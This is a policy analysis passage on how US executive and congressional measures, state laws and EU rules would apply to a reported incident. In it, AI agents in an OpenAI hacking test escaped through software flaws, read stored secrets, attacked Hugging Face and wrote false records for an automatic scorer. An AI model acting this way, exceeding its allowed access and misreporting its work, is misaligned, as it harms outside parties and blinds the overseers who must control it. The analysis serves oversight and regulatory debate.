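The executive order came ten days before the Fable 5 shutdown. Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) report in *New AI Executive Order* that the White House had cancelled an earlier version after technology leaders had arrived for the signing. Under the final version, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the reviews to build on voluntary testing agreements major developers already have with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre.

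How voluntary this cooperation is depends on what happens to a company that declines. After losing its best model for 18 days, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help with the tests, and computing power. OpenAI limited the GPT-5.6 preview at the government's request in the same month. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) called the resulting environment ad hoc. Other developers can't look up the standard they have to meet, though they can see what might happen if they refuse.

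The state laws depend on disclosure. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, Illinois requires companies to cover the risks of internal use in their frameworks and to send the state periodic summaries. This lets officials learn how a company assesses its internal models, but they don't approve the models before staff start using them. Illinois also requires audits, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds that the auditors must be independent, know the field and examine internal controls. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

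The European rules go further. Companies that sign the code must assess loss of control, consider staged access, and restrict or withdraw a model if they cannot make its risks acceptable. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. But the act mainly covers models on that market, and its preamble leaves room to exempt purely internal uses that affect nobody else.

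Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require companies to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The homeland security secretary would order the company to act, usually starting with milder measures such as cutting the system's computing power, but the government would not have its own switch, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*.

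The secretary could intervene if a system sabotaged a shutdown, hid its actions from monitors or pursued a goal its developer never intended. The secretary could also intervene if unintended conduct caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough, and fears that companies would only meet its minimum standard. His objection about speed is persuasive against the emergency orders. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of stored secrets in under six hours, probably less time than several government departments would need to agree on an order. The objection does not apply to the duty to maintain a means of shutdown, which a company could use without waiting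 for anyone. Regular drills would make that duty more effective, since they might reveal a forgotten copy of the model before an emergency.

### Would anyone have had to report or stop the Hugging Face attack?

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused no deaths or injuries and no harm from a risk of that size.

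The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It exempts tests designed to provoke such deception. ExploitGym was designed to provoke hacking rather than deception, so the exemption might not apply. But the agents got out mostly by exploiting software flaws, and their false records were meant for the automatic scorer, so OpenAI could have argued in good faith that it had nothing to report.

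New York and Illinois follow much of California's approach but set shorter deadlines. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that a report in Illinois must state whether the incident involved internal use. In Europe, the code requires a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of the company learning that its model was involved. The attack was probably such a breach. Most of the agents ran on a research model that was never for sale, but some used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on general release since 9 July.

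The next table shows when a report would have been due under each rule if the reporting period had started on 27 June, when staff saw agents using the package server to get into OpenAI's network, or on 20 July, when the company learned that the agents had attacked Hugging Face. The due dates assume that each rule was in force and that the events qualified.

| Rule | Due, counting from 27 June | Due, counting from 20 July |
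|---|---|---|
| New York and Illinois, 72 hours | 30 June | 23 July |
| EU code, five days | 2 July | 25 July |
| California, 15 days | 12 July | 4 August |

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, so none of these deadlines would have made it disclose the attack sooner. A duty to report the earlier break-in might have mattered. With a 72-hour limit, officials would have known a week before OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July. With California's limit, they might not have heard until the agents were already on Hugging Face's servers. A state agency could not have ordered OpenAI to keep the tests paused, but writing the report might have alerted people who knew about the messages in May to the 27 June discovery.

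Nobody outside OpenAI had a clear power to stop the attack either. The executive order deals with the release of models, and the European Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers. The attack prompted the Kill Switch Act, but even that bill might not have applied. Although the agents were pursuing a goal that OpenAI never intended, the bill covers companies that sell outside access to a system and earn at least $500 million a year from it, according to Anadolu's summary. The research model behind most of the attack earned nothing from customers. If Congress wants to prevent a repeat, the bill should cover powerful models as soon as a company starts to train or test them.

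Any official would also have needed to know about the attack. The government could act against Fable 5 within a day of Amazon's call because outsiders had access to the model and could test its safeguards. Only OpenAI could see what was happening in its own tests, and its leaders didn't know for most of July. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the bill would require companies to tell the government about failures, but companies can report only what their staff notice and pass on.

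Illinois has gone furthest in giving employees a way to report what they know. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting channel at each large developer, with monthly updates for the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. Covered employees can also call a state hotline. A member of the team that noticed the agents' messages in May could have used the channel or the hotline. But a quarterly summary might have reached OpenAI's directors only after the attack, so a serious report needs a faster route to someone who can stop the tests.
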